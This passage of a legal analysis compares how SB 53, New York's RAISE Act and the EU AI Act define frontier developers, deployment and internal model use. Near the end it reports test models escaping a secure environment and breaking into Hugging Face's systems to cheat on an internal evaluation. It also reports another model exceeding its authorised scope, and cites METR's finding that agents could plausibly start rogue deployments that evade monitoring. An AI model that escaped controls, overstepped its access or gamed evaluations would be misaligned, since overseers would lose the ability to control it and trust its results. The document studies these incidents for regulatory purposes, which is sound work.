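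If a large group puts its frontier model in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, the parent's revenue still makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer, so the duties apply. But if the subsidiary can't pay a penalty, the attorney general now has to rely on ordinary company law, under which courts are reluctant to make a parent pay. This probably matters less than it would have in 2025. The original bill allowed penalties for a first violation of up to 5% of the compute cost of a developer's frontier models, or $42 million if that cost was $840 million. The amended act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and few companies would restructure to avoid that.

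New York exempts universities only "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models, so a university that sold access to a frontier model would lose the exemption for that activity. S. 8828 limits the exemption to institutions in New York State and adds one for Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing facilities. Empire AI's exemption isn't limited to academic research. SB 53 has no exemption for universities, as Morrison Foerster points out. Many large universities take in far more than $500 million a year, so one that trained a frontier model could be a large frontier developer in California, though few could afford to train one at today's costs.

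The exemption for academic research is easy to defend on its own, but without a transfer clause it could leave a frontier model with no developer covered by the act. If a New York university trained a model as research and sold all the rights to a company, the university could claim the exemption and the company could say that it had not trained the model. The original bill would have made the company the large developer. Under the amended act, the state would have to argue that the sale was not academic research, or that the university and the company had acted in concert from the start.

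### The EU's provider

The EU AI Act puts its duties on the provider, which is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A person or body that offers its model for free is still a provider. Public authorities can be providers, whereas New York's definition of a person covers only nongovernmental organisations.

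None of the changes to the example laboratory would affect its duties in the EU. Its model took 50 times the compute that creates the presumption of systemic risk, so if it places the model on the European market, it has the full set of duties whether or not it has a rich parent company. The same is true of the laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no revenue, as long as it releases a model. If it never does, the definition of a provider is harder to apply, because it requires a market release as well as development.

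The EU and California definitions can also cover different companies. Suppose a bank pays a laboratory to train a frontier model, then releases the model in its own name. In the EU, the bank is the provider, because a provider can have a model developed by someone else. In California, the laboratory is clearly a frontier developer because it trained the model. The bank is one only if commissioning a model counts as having "initiated the training", which is arguable.

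The EU definition is harder to apply to the sale of a model. A company that buys a finished model and releases it under its own name did not develop the model, and arguably did not have it developed. The seller may then be the provider, if the sale placed the model on the market. A buyer that substantially modifies the model can become a provider too.

The EU AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, regardless of what type of institution develops them. A company's research department can therefore use the exemption, and a university that offers a model to the public for general use has the same duties as a company.

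### Regulating the company instead of the model

In all three regimes, a company with no covered model has no frontier duties, however much it spends on AI. While SB 53 was still before the legislature, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should first define which companies it covers. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest a law could use spending on compute instead.

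Their case for attaching duties to companies rather than individual models is partly practical. The group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do, so lawmakers would have to update the trigger less often. Nobody would have to settle which operations count as training. And a company could not avoid its duties by disputing whether one product is a frontier model. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would have had no legal effect, because the duties would have attached to OpenAI.

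Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't come from any one model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Risks can also come from a combination of models. In one example, a developer has a highly autonomous model with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might be fairly safe alone but not when combined with the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products and risks change constantly. They contrast AI developers with drug companies, which need approval for each drug.

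They still want duties to take some account of models. A covered company might report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and report separately when it makes a decision likely to make them much more capable. It would not have to decide whether an update was a "new model".

SB 53 partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Its trigger combines a test of the model with a test of company size, which they had described as a possible intermediate step, and the framework it requires covers matters such as internal governance and the security of model weights. But the upper tier depends on revenue, not spending, so the example laboratory is in California's lower tier. It spent about $840 million on one training run, and with salaries and failed experiments its spending could easily pass $1 billion, which would bring it under Ball and Ramakrishnan's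 clause.

They first address the objection that a developer could evade the threshold by dividing its spending among several companies so that none of them passes it. They reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this elsewhere, for example with the common-control tests used in banking, and that so few companies are at the frontier that any attempt would be obvious. This is persuasive if lawmakers write such a test. However, the sample clause has no provision for affiliates, and New York's experience shows that a clause against evasion can be removed before a law takes effect.

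A spending test would also be hard to apply, because a company would have to decide how much of an engineer's salary, or of a data centre that also serves customers, counts as covered research. The sample clause limits covered research to work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building broadly capable models with reasoning comparable to or better than a typical person's, so a company could classify a project as product development instead. Disputes over which spending counts would replace those over which operations count, and private companies don't usually publish their research budgets. The duty to report major decisions would bring back some of the old arguments, because someone has to judge whether an expected gain in capability is large enough.

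Ball and Ramakrishnan think under-inclusion may be a more serious objection. If dangerous abilities become cheap to develop, companies that spend far less than $1 billion could build models that help people make biological weapons. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, since the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own. They suggest separate rules for companies that trail the frontier, if there are few enough of them, and heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient, but they admit that they have no very good answer.

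## When a model counts as deployed or placed on the market

A covered company owes some duties for a covered model only when the model reaches people outside the company. California and New York call this deployment, and the EU calls it placing on the market. The definitions depend on who can use the model, what for and, in New York and the EU, where. Labels such as "preview" and "experimental", which Google relied on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, appear in none of them.

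### "Deploy" in SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it gives a third party access to the model for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Any one of these is enough, so a model counts as deployed whether customers can only use it through a chat window or can also download the weights to copy and modify it.

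A model counts as deployed or placed on the market if it is available to just one third party, even if that party does not pay, has signed a confidentiality agreement or knows that the model is unfinished.

SB 53 does not define "third party". An independent customer is clearly one, and an employee of the developer is not. A parent company is a harder case, because the law defines "affiliate" for its revenue test but leaves open whether an affiliate is a third party. A developer that gave a model to its parent company's engineers could argue that it had not deployed the model. That argument would fail once the parent built the model into a product for its customers.

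A model probably still counts as deployed or placed on the market if its developer sells a product that runs on it instead of direct access. Claude Security, an Anthropic product, scans a customer's code for flaws and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, runs on the model of that name. A customer who runs the scanner is using the model, even without choosing the prompts.

### The exception for developing and evaluating a model

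Giving a third party access is not deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. The law needs an exception like this because a large developer's transparency report must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. If their access counted as deployment, the developer would have to publish the report before the evaluators had tested anything. The exception also covers contractors who write training examples or rate a model's answers.

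A developer could argue that the exception covers almost any release, because users report errors and their conversations show where the model fails. The word "primary" limits this argument, since evaluation has to be the main reason for the access. When a company advertises a free model to millions of people, its main reason is to get them to use the model, not to evaluate it.

It is not entirely clear whose purpose counts. The wording suggests it is the developer's, because the developer makes the model available. But a court would probably not accept the developer's stated purpose without checking it. It could look at what the contract allows, how many recipients there are, whether they pay and whether they have to report results.

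The exception also covers only work on "the frontier model", meaning the model that the third party receives. A developer that releases one model to collect training data for its successor would have trouble relying on the exception, unless the successor was really a later version of the same model.

When a developer gives a bank a month's early access to a model, the primary purpose is evaluation if the bank runs a set of test questions and sends back the scores. The developer has probably deployed the model if the bank's programmers use it for their daily work, even if they fill in a survey every Friday. Many early-access programmes fall between these two cases, where the developer has the most room to read "deployed" narrowly.

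The exception depends on the main purpose of making a model available, so it could cover a test with thousands of participants but not access for a single paying customer. For example, developers sometimes put an unnamed model on a public website where visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one. Anyone can use the model there, but the main purpose is arguably to evaluate it.

### When the transparency report is due

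The transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, so the definition of "deploy" determines the deadline. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's model card would have been three weeks late.

A developer that wrongly treats a release as an evaluation mainly delays this report, because the duties to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers do not depend on deployment.

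The deadline is also not especially hard to meet. A developer can include the required information in a system card or model card, and can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The early deadline has a drawback. If a developer gives a model to partners in May and to the public in August, the report is due in May, when the intended uses and restrictions may be quite different from those at the public launch. In August, the developer could argue that the model is no longer "new" and needs no second report unless it has been substantially modified. California could reply that the public launch is also a deployment of a new model. The statute does not clearly settle this.

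### New York's territorial limit

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same definition of "deploy" as California's law, with the same exception and the same deadline for the transparency report. It also covers a frontier model only if the model is "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York.

This limit is unlikely to exclude many models. A developer that trains a model in Texas and has one customer in Manhattan has deployed the model partly in New York. To stay outside the act, it would have to avoid developing the model in the state, turn away New York customers and probably avoid running the model on servers there. Most companies would find that far more expensive than writing a report.

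The act does not define "operating". A model that runs in a New York data centre but serves only customers elsewhere is probably operating in the state. It is less clear whether a model is operating in the state when a Texan customer uses it on a business trip to New York.

A large frontier developer must also have its disclosure statement on file before it deploys a frontier model in New York, and the state can charge it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

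SB 53 has no clause limiting it to California, but California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply to conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. A foreign developer with no offices or customers in California would therefore have a good argument that SB 53 does not cover it. The presumption makes little difference to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all have their headquarters in the state.

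### Placing a model on the EU market

Under the EU definitions quoted in the European Commission's guidelines, placing a model on the market means making it available on the Union market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

The Commission's examples include giving access through an API, a cloud service, a chatbot or a mobile app, and uploading a model to a public repository. Copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure also counts, which suggests that one customer can be enough, as in California.

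The commercial activity requirement might exclude some releases. A company that offers a free chatbot to attract subscribers would still meet it, because free supply counts. A hobbyist who shares a model with friends probably would not. A charity or university laboratory that publishes a model is harder to classify. The Commission refers to its general guide to EU product rules and calls for case-by-case assessment.

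The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". This exclusion ends once the model is on the market, even if the developer is still experimenting with it. California's similar exception depends only on purpose, so a developer can give evaluators access to a model at any time without that access counting as deployment.

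The maker of an "experimental" chatbot therefore can't rely on the exclusion if opening the chatbot to Europeans counted as supplying it commercially. It would have to show that it was not supplying the model commercially at all, which would be difficult for a company that sells other AI services.

Developers sometimes benefit from having a model count as released earlier. The EU gives models that were on its market before 2 August 2025 extra time to comply, so a developer that opened a public preview that July and made the model generally available in September would want the preview to count as placing on the market. In California, the same developer would usually prefer that a preview not count as deployment.

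Some EU duties depend on placing the model on the market. The provider must have technical documentation for the model and publish a summary of its training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it places the model on the market. The EU does not require a public safety report at release.

For a systemic-risk model, the duties to notify the Commission and assess risks can begin well before release, so delaying the market date does not necessarily delay them. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act. Companies that sign it must finish a full risk assessment before they place the model on the market, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a commentary by the law firm CMS.

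### Withholding a model from the Union

A developer that offers a model only outside the EU has not placed it on the EU market, but one of its customers may do so. Suppose an American laboratory supplies a model to an American software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in France. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and the laboratory to be its provider, even though the laboratory never dealt with anyone in Europe.

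The laboratory can avoid this by excluding "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the Union, including use inside other companies' systems. If the software company sells its program in France anyway, it becomes the provider of the model.

This prevents a model from entering the EU without a provider. But a single licence term can move the duties from the company that trained the model to one that may know little about its training or risks. The software company would have to get that information from the laboratory, which has already refused to serve the European market. The exclusion is more likely to keep the program out of Europe than to produce a well-documented model.

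A model can also cause harm in Europe when nobody there has access to it. CMS considers it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack European systems, since the Act extends to some AI systems whose output people use in the Union. The argument for covering the model's developer seems weak, because the rule on output refers to AI systems, while the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place models on the market.

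The Commission has taken a broader view of what developers have promised. When Anthropic withheld a model from Europe in April 2026, a Commission spokesman said the company had committed to the Code of Practice, which included assessing and reducing a service's risks whether or not it was offered in Europe, according to GMT8 Press. In May, the spokesman told reporters that the issue was not whether Europeans had access, according to *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. But a commitment under a voluntary code is different from a legal duty under the Act, and the Commission might struggle to enforce it for a model that never reached the Union market.

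### Five kinds of release

The table applies the three laws to five kinds of release, assuming that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train and that the laws cover its developer.

| Release | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public chatbot labelled "experimental" | Deployed on the first day | The same, if New Yorkers can use it | Placed on the market when people in the EU can first use it |
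| Access for selected partners to do their own work | Probably deployed when the first partner gets access | The same, if a partner uses it in New York | Probably placed on the market if a partner in the EU gets access |
| Staged rollout | Deployed at the first stage that is not mainly for development or evaluation | The same, once the model has a link to New York | Placed on the market at the first commercial stage that includes the EU |
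| Unpaid testing by outside evaluators | Not deployed | Not deployed | Probably not placed on the market |
| Open-weight upload | Deployed at upload | The same, if New Yorkers can download it | Placed on the market at upload, if the upload is commercial and open to the EU |

The first row is the least doubtful. It would be hard to believe a developer who called the release of a general chatbot a large evaluation, since people can use the chatbot for anything they like.

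#### Selected partners: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to a large increase in capabilities. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it to selected organisations for defensive work.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations could use the model to scan their own and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June, it began adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners were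 by then using the model to write patches.

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview a frontier model, but there seems to be no public figure for its training compute. If that compute exceeded California's threshold, Anthropic very probably deployed the model under California's definition, because the partners were using it to evaluate their software, and evaluating the model itself was at most a secondary aim. Anthropic called the programme a "research preview" and promised to publish what it learned, but it described the goal as securing critical software.

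The date of deployment is less certain. The April announcement links to the system card, which could serve as the transparency report if it contained everything SB 53 requires. But many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks". If they were using it mainly to protect their systems, a report first published on 7 April would have been late. If they were mainly testing the model, the exception covered those weeks. The terms of this early access do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell which was the case.

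New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, JPMorganChase's access to the model would probably have brought the model within the law's territorial limit, because the bank is based in New York City.

The EU's position is the hardest to determine. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the preview went mainly to American companies, and Anthropic did not name the countries it added in June. If even one partner in the Union received access to protect its own systems, the Commission's examples suggest that Anthropic placed the model on the market. The same question would arise if an American partner's engineers used the model from a Dublin office.

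CMS thinks Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Project Glasswing probably did not involve any. That is hard to reconcile with the partners' work, which included scanning and patching software that people already used. The argument is weaker still for later versions such as Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic sells to vetted organisations from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

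In California, counting partner access as deployment requires only one extra report, which may be part of a system card the developer would have written anyway. Public information about the risks is also worthwhile when a few dozen large companies have a powerful hacking tool. The case for leniency is stronger where the duties are heavy. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes access for vetted partners as a way to reduce the risk of misuse and give defenders time to adapt. If giving access to the first partner triggered heavy duties, a developer might instead keep the model to itself or wait and release it to everyone at once.

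#### A staged rollout: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, beginning with a limited set of organisations. Under SB 53, the deadline for such a release falls at the first stage in which outsiders receive the model mainly for their own use, even if ordinary subscribers get access later. If the first stage was really a test, the deadline moves to the next one, so developers have a reason to describe their early customers as testers.

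The three laws can give different dates for one rollout. Suppose a developer based in California gives a model to 20 companies in Texas on 3 March 2027, to subscribers across the United States on 10 March and to users in the EU on 1 April. California's report is due by 3 March and New York's by 10 March, assuming the model had no earlier link to New York. Under EU law, the developer places the model on the market on 1 April. The developer would probably publish one report for both states by 3 March, so New York's later date would make little difference.

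The stages may also involve different versions of a model. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and that it added safeguards to the Fable line so that it could release the model's abilities more broadly. If a developer has already published a report on one version, its duty to publish another for the second depends on whether it has "substantially modified" the model.

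#### Outside evaluators

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, is a typical outside evaluator. Anthropic cites METR's testing in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The exception in California and New York clearly covers access for this kind of work, whether or not the evaluator is paid, because the exception depends on the purpose of the access.

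In the EU, giving an evaluator free access is not enough by itself to show that a model has not been placed on the market, since free supply can be commercial. The developer has a better argument if the model is not already on the market and the evaluator may only test it, because the developer is then still using the model for research and development, with the evaluator's help.

An organisation that is given access to a model to evaluate it may later start using it for other work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported in September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 after months of negotiation. California's exception applies to ENISA's access as long as it is testing what the model can do, but if it starts using the model to search European networks for flaws, the primary purpose has changed. Neither SB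 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies what happens then, but the developer would be safest publishing its report before allowing the new use.

#### Open weights

A developer that uploads a model's weights for anyone to download makes the model available for use, copying and modification. It could claim that it wants researchers to evaluate the model, but it cannot limit what people do with their copies or take them back. A private download for three named research groups, under a contract that allows only testing, would be much easier to defend as evaluation.

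The European Commission treats the first upload of a model to a public repository as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it directly. The developer that uploaded the model is the provider, and the company that runs the repository is not responsible for the model.

A developer might add a licence term that forbids use in the Union. The Commission's rule on excluding the Union concerns models that a customer outside the Union builds into its own system, and it fits less well when people in the Union can download the weights. A developer that also blocked European downloads could argue more strongly that it had never supplied the model there. Copies would probably still reach Europe through other websites, and the Commission would then have to decide whether the developer's exclusion was clear enough or whether someone else had become the provider.

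## Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before launch, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary. Staff might use such a model for recruitment or legal work. Researchers worry most about its use in AI research, where a model helps design and train its successors and people may lose the ability to check the results.

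METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. The companies took part voluntarily and don't have to do so again. Any of them could have dropped out without the public being told.

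### What SB 53 requires

Internal use is not deployment under SB 53, because no third party receives the model, so it never triggers a transparency report. Other provisions cover it, mostly for large frontier developers. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer's published safety framework must describe how it:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally";
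- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering, including by its own staff;
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The developer must then follow what it wrote. The first item treats a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company as comparable to a decision to release it, although the statute does not define "extensively".

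A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. The law sets no minimum frequency for the assessments, so a developer that made no new assessment in a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. This argument is limited by the requirement that the developer's framework explain how it assesses internal use.

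Even on the three-month schedule, a summary can arrive too late to serve as a warning. Pistillo cites a METR estimate that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Suppose a developer sends summaries on 1 January and 1 April. It assesses a new model and starts using it on 10 January, then releases it on 10 March. The state first receives a summary covering the model on 1 April, three weeks after the release and after the public transparency report is out. The summaries are more useful for models that stay inside the company for longer.

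The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff who need the information. An earlier version of the bill required developers to disclose these assessments publicly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that requirement among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. A detailed account of how a model might evade monitoring could help someone misuse it, which is a reason for some secrecy. Lawmakers could have addressed that concern without making the summaries confidential, because SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents to protect security and trade secrets.

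### New York's original wording

New York's RAISE bill, as introduced, covered internal use much more directly. It defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties. A developer whose employees used a model for their daily work would therefore have deployed it, even if nobody else had access.

The definition had exceptions for use that was reasonably necessary to train or develop "the frontier model", to evaluate it "or other frontier models", or to comply with the law. Only the evaluation exception covered other models. A developer could therefore have used one model to grade another without this counting as deployment, but using it to write training code for its successor, the use that most worries researchers, would probably have counted.

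Before deploying a model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Because "deploy" included "use", this prohibition would have banned some internal uses.

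The drawback was that very minor use could trigger the duties. An engineer debugging an unfinished model would arguably have deployed it by asking it to draft an email. California's word "extensively" is vague, but it avoids this result.

The version the legislature passed in June 2025 appears to have kept the word "use". S. 8828, which rewrote the act in 2026, limits "deploy" to making a model available to third parties and drops the ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk.

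New York's final law, in the State Senate's text, handles internal use much as California's does, with the same three items in the framework and confidential summaries. It goes further in three ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each item, and it can depart from the three-month schedule only if the state's new oversight office agrees. The office can also share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

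New York's territorial limit matters more for internal models, which have no customers, than for released models, which almost always have customers in New York. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its staff in California use it, the act arguably does not apply, because the model is not "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. The act could apply if an employee used the model in a Manhattan office.

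### Recital 97 and internal processes in the EU

The EU's duties for general-purpose models depend on placing a model on the market, so they seem not to cover a model used only inside the company. Recital 97, a paragraph in the AI Act's preamble, makes this less certain because it exempts a provider's own model used for "purely internal processes" only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

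The European Commission's guidelines turn this exemption into a rule for when an internal model is covered. They treat the model as placed on the market if the company needs the internal processes that use it to supply a product or service to outsiders, or if those processes affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that screens job applicants in Dublin would probably be covered because it affects their rights. An unreleased model that checks every request to a public chatbot would probably be covered too, if the chatbot could not run safely without it.

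AI research is a harder case. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code for its next product could argue that the model is helpful but not essential, because its engineers could do the same work more slowly. That argument would become less convincing as the model took over more of the work.

Pistillo's main argument for wider coverage relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with other software. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Recital 97 adds that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Companies usually connect internal models to tools, code and data, so on this reading most internal use in the Union would bring the model within the Act.

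Pistillo finds this more persuasive than arguing that "placing on the market" directly includes use in the provider's own business, because that reading would leave little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Pistillo also points out that excluding internal general-purpose models could oddly leave the Act covering weaker internal systems but not the more capable ones.

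There are good arguments against this reading. The Act's scope clause mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models, which suggests that the legislators meant to treat them differently. The exemption for internal processes in Recital 97 applies "in any case", so it may hold even when a company has built the model into a system. A recital can help a court interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them. A court might refuse to treat a model as on the market if nobody outside the company had received it.

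A developer could also rely on two research exclusions in the Act. The first covers research, testing or development activity on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reads this as covering work on the model itself, but not work that the company later does with it. The second covers models built and used solely for scientific research and development, so a general-purpose model that also helps the legal department would not qualify.

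It is less clear whether a model built only for AI research would qualify, because the Act distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research without defining either. Pistillo borrows a test based on the scale and purpose of the research from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that test, training a small model to behave deceptively for study would be scientific, while using a model to find ways to run chips more efficiently would be product-oriented. Pistillo accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale and basic AI research can end up in a product.

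Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's rules cover models used only inside the company. The case for coverage seems strongest when staff in the EU use a model for work that a commercial service depends on, and weakest when a company uses it only for research in California. The question matters less if the company later releases the model in the EU, because the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the model's risks from the main pre-training run onwards.

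### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped a secure environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

Testing the pre-release model internally did not require a transparency report, but SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents does not depend on deployment. The state's reporting mechanism includes a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. The statute, reproduced by AGORA, recognises four kinds of incident. The table applies them to the breach, assuming the models passed the compute threshold.

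| Kind of incident | What must have happened | The July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Apparent loss of control, but no known injury |
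| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, so it covers the type of conduct involved in the breach. But on the most natural reading, such a risk materialises only when the harm reaches that scale.

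Deception is the only category that does not require actual harm, so it offers the best argument that OpenAI had to report. Escaping a test environment subverts the developer's controls, but the statute also requires "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and exploiting a security flaw is not necessarily deceptive. Cheating on an evaluation is closer to deception because it gives the developer a false picture of what the model can do. OpenAI could reply that a test score is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, although the score arguably becomes part of OpenAI's controls if it helps decide whether a model is safe to release.

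The deception category excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is sensible, because a developer that provokes deception to study it should not have to report every instance. It probably would not have covered the breach, because OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, which invited the model to hack a practice target and was not designed to make it deceive its developer.

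The behaviour would also need to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, which is fairly strong evidence that the models could cause serious harm without human direction. Still, the law has no test for how large the increase must be.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting duties under state laws, including California's. But a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

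There seems to be no public record of OpenAI reporting the breach to the state under SB 53. OpenAI may still have reported it, because Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a confidential channel, and incident reports are exempt from the public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce annual reports on the incidents it reviews, but these will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

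OpenAI could also have described the breach in a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments. Whether it had to may depend on whether testing a model counts as "internal use", a term SB 53 does not define. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, so a company could argue that testing is part of development. If that is right, the summaries would not have to cover breaches during testing, such as the one in July.

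The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that OpenAI disclosed its models' role itself. SB 53 did not require a report of the breach, more because of the law's injury requirements than because the models were in internal testing. The Assembly committee's analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident, presumably including loss of control, to cases that actually result in harm. Without the injury requirement, the breach would very likely have been reportable.

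The RAISE bill as introduced would probably have required a report too. Its definition of a safety incident included a frontier model autonomously doing something a user had not requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. Neither had to injure anyone, but the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. The amended act keeps the 72-hour limit but copies California's four kinds of incident, so a similar breach in 2027 would raise the same doubts.

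The injury requirements do prevent trivial reports, such as one about a coding agent that is out of control only in the sense that it keeps editing a file after its user tells it to stop. But LawAI argues that incident reporting is valuable because companies know much more than governments about the technology and its risks. Governments can get that information from a report of a serious near miss before anyone is hurt. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that companies do not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk. An employee responsible for safety can report such a danger to the attorney general, though, and is protected from retaliation.

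If GPT-5.6 Sol was a systemic-risk model on the EU market, OpenAI already had duties for it, including reporting serious incidents, though the breach might not have qualified as one. The pre-release model's status is less certain. If that model came from the same pre-training run as one already on the market, the Commission would treat it as part of the other model's lifecycle. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue that it was still testing the model and that the Act did not yet cover it.

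In September, three state lawmakers responded to the breach by calling for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). One of them was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Assuming the model passed the compute threshold, SB 53 requires a transparency report only if OpenAI deploys it. If OpenAI never deploys it, the company may never have to publish the test results.

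The results probably did not amount to a critical safety incident. A model can exceed its authority without deceiving anyone, and if the tests were designed to provoke deception, the exception for evaluations would apply. This outcome is easier to defend than the one in July, because the tests worked as intended. A developer that had to report every worrying result might do less to find them.

OpenAI's staff could still be using the model even though its release was shelved, but there seems to be no public information about whether they are. If they are, OpenAI's framework must cover the risks of that use, and the company must send California summaries of any assessments it makes of them. New York will require much the same from January 2027 if the model has a link to the state. The original RAISE bill would have counted any use as deployment unless it was for development, evaluation or legal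 compliance. OpenAI would have had to publish a protocol before deploying the model internally, and could not have deployed it at all if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

How EU law treats GPT-6.1 Astra depends on how OpenAI built it. If it is a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra, as its name suggests, the Commission would regard the two as one model. OpenAI would then have to keep assessing the risks of the shelved version as well, assuming that GPT-6 Astra is on the Union market as a systemic-risk model. If OpenAI pre-trained GPT-6.1 Astra separately, it is a new model that has not reached the market, and whether EU law covers it depends on how Recital 97 is read, which is disputed.

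## Who can change the definitions, and in which direction

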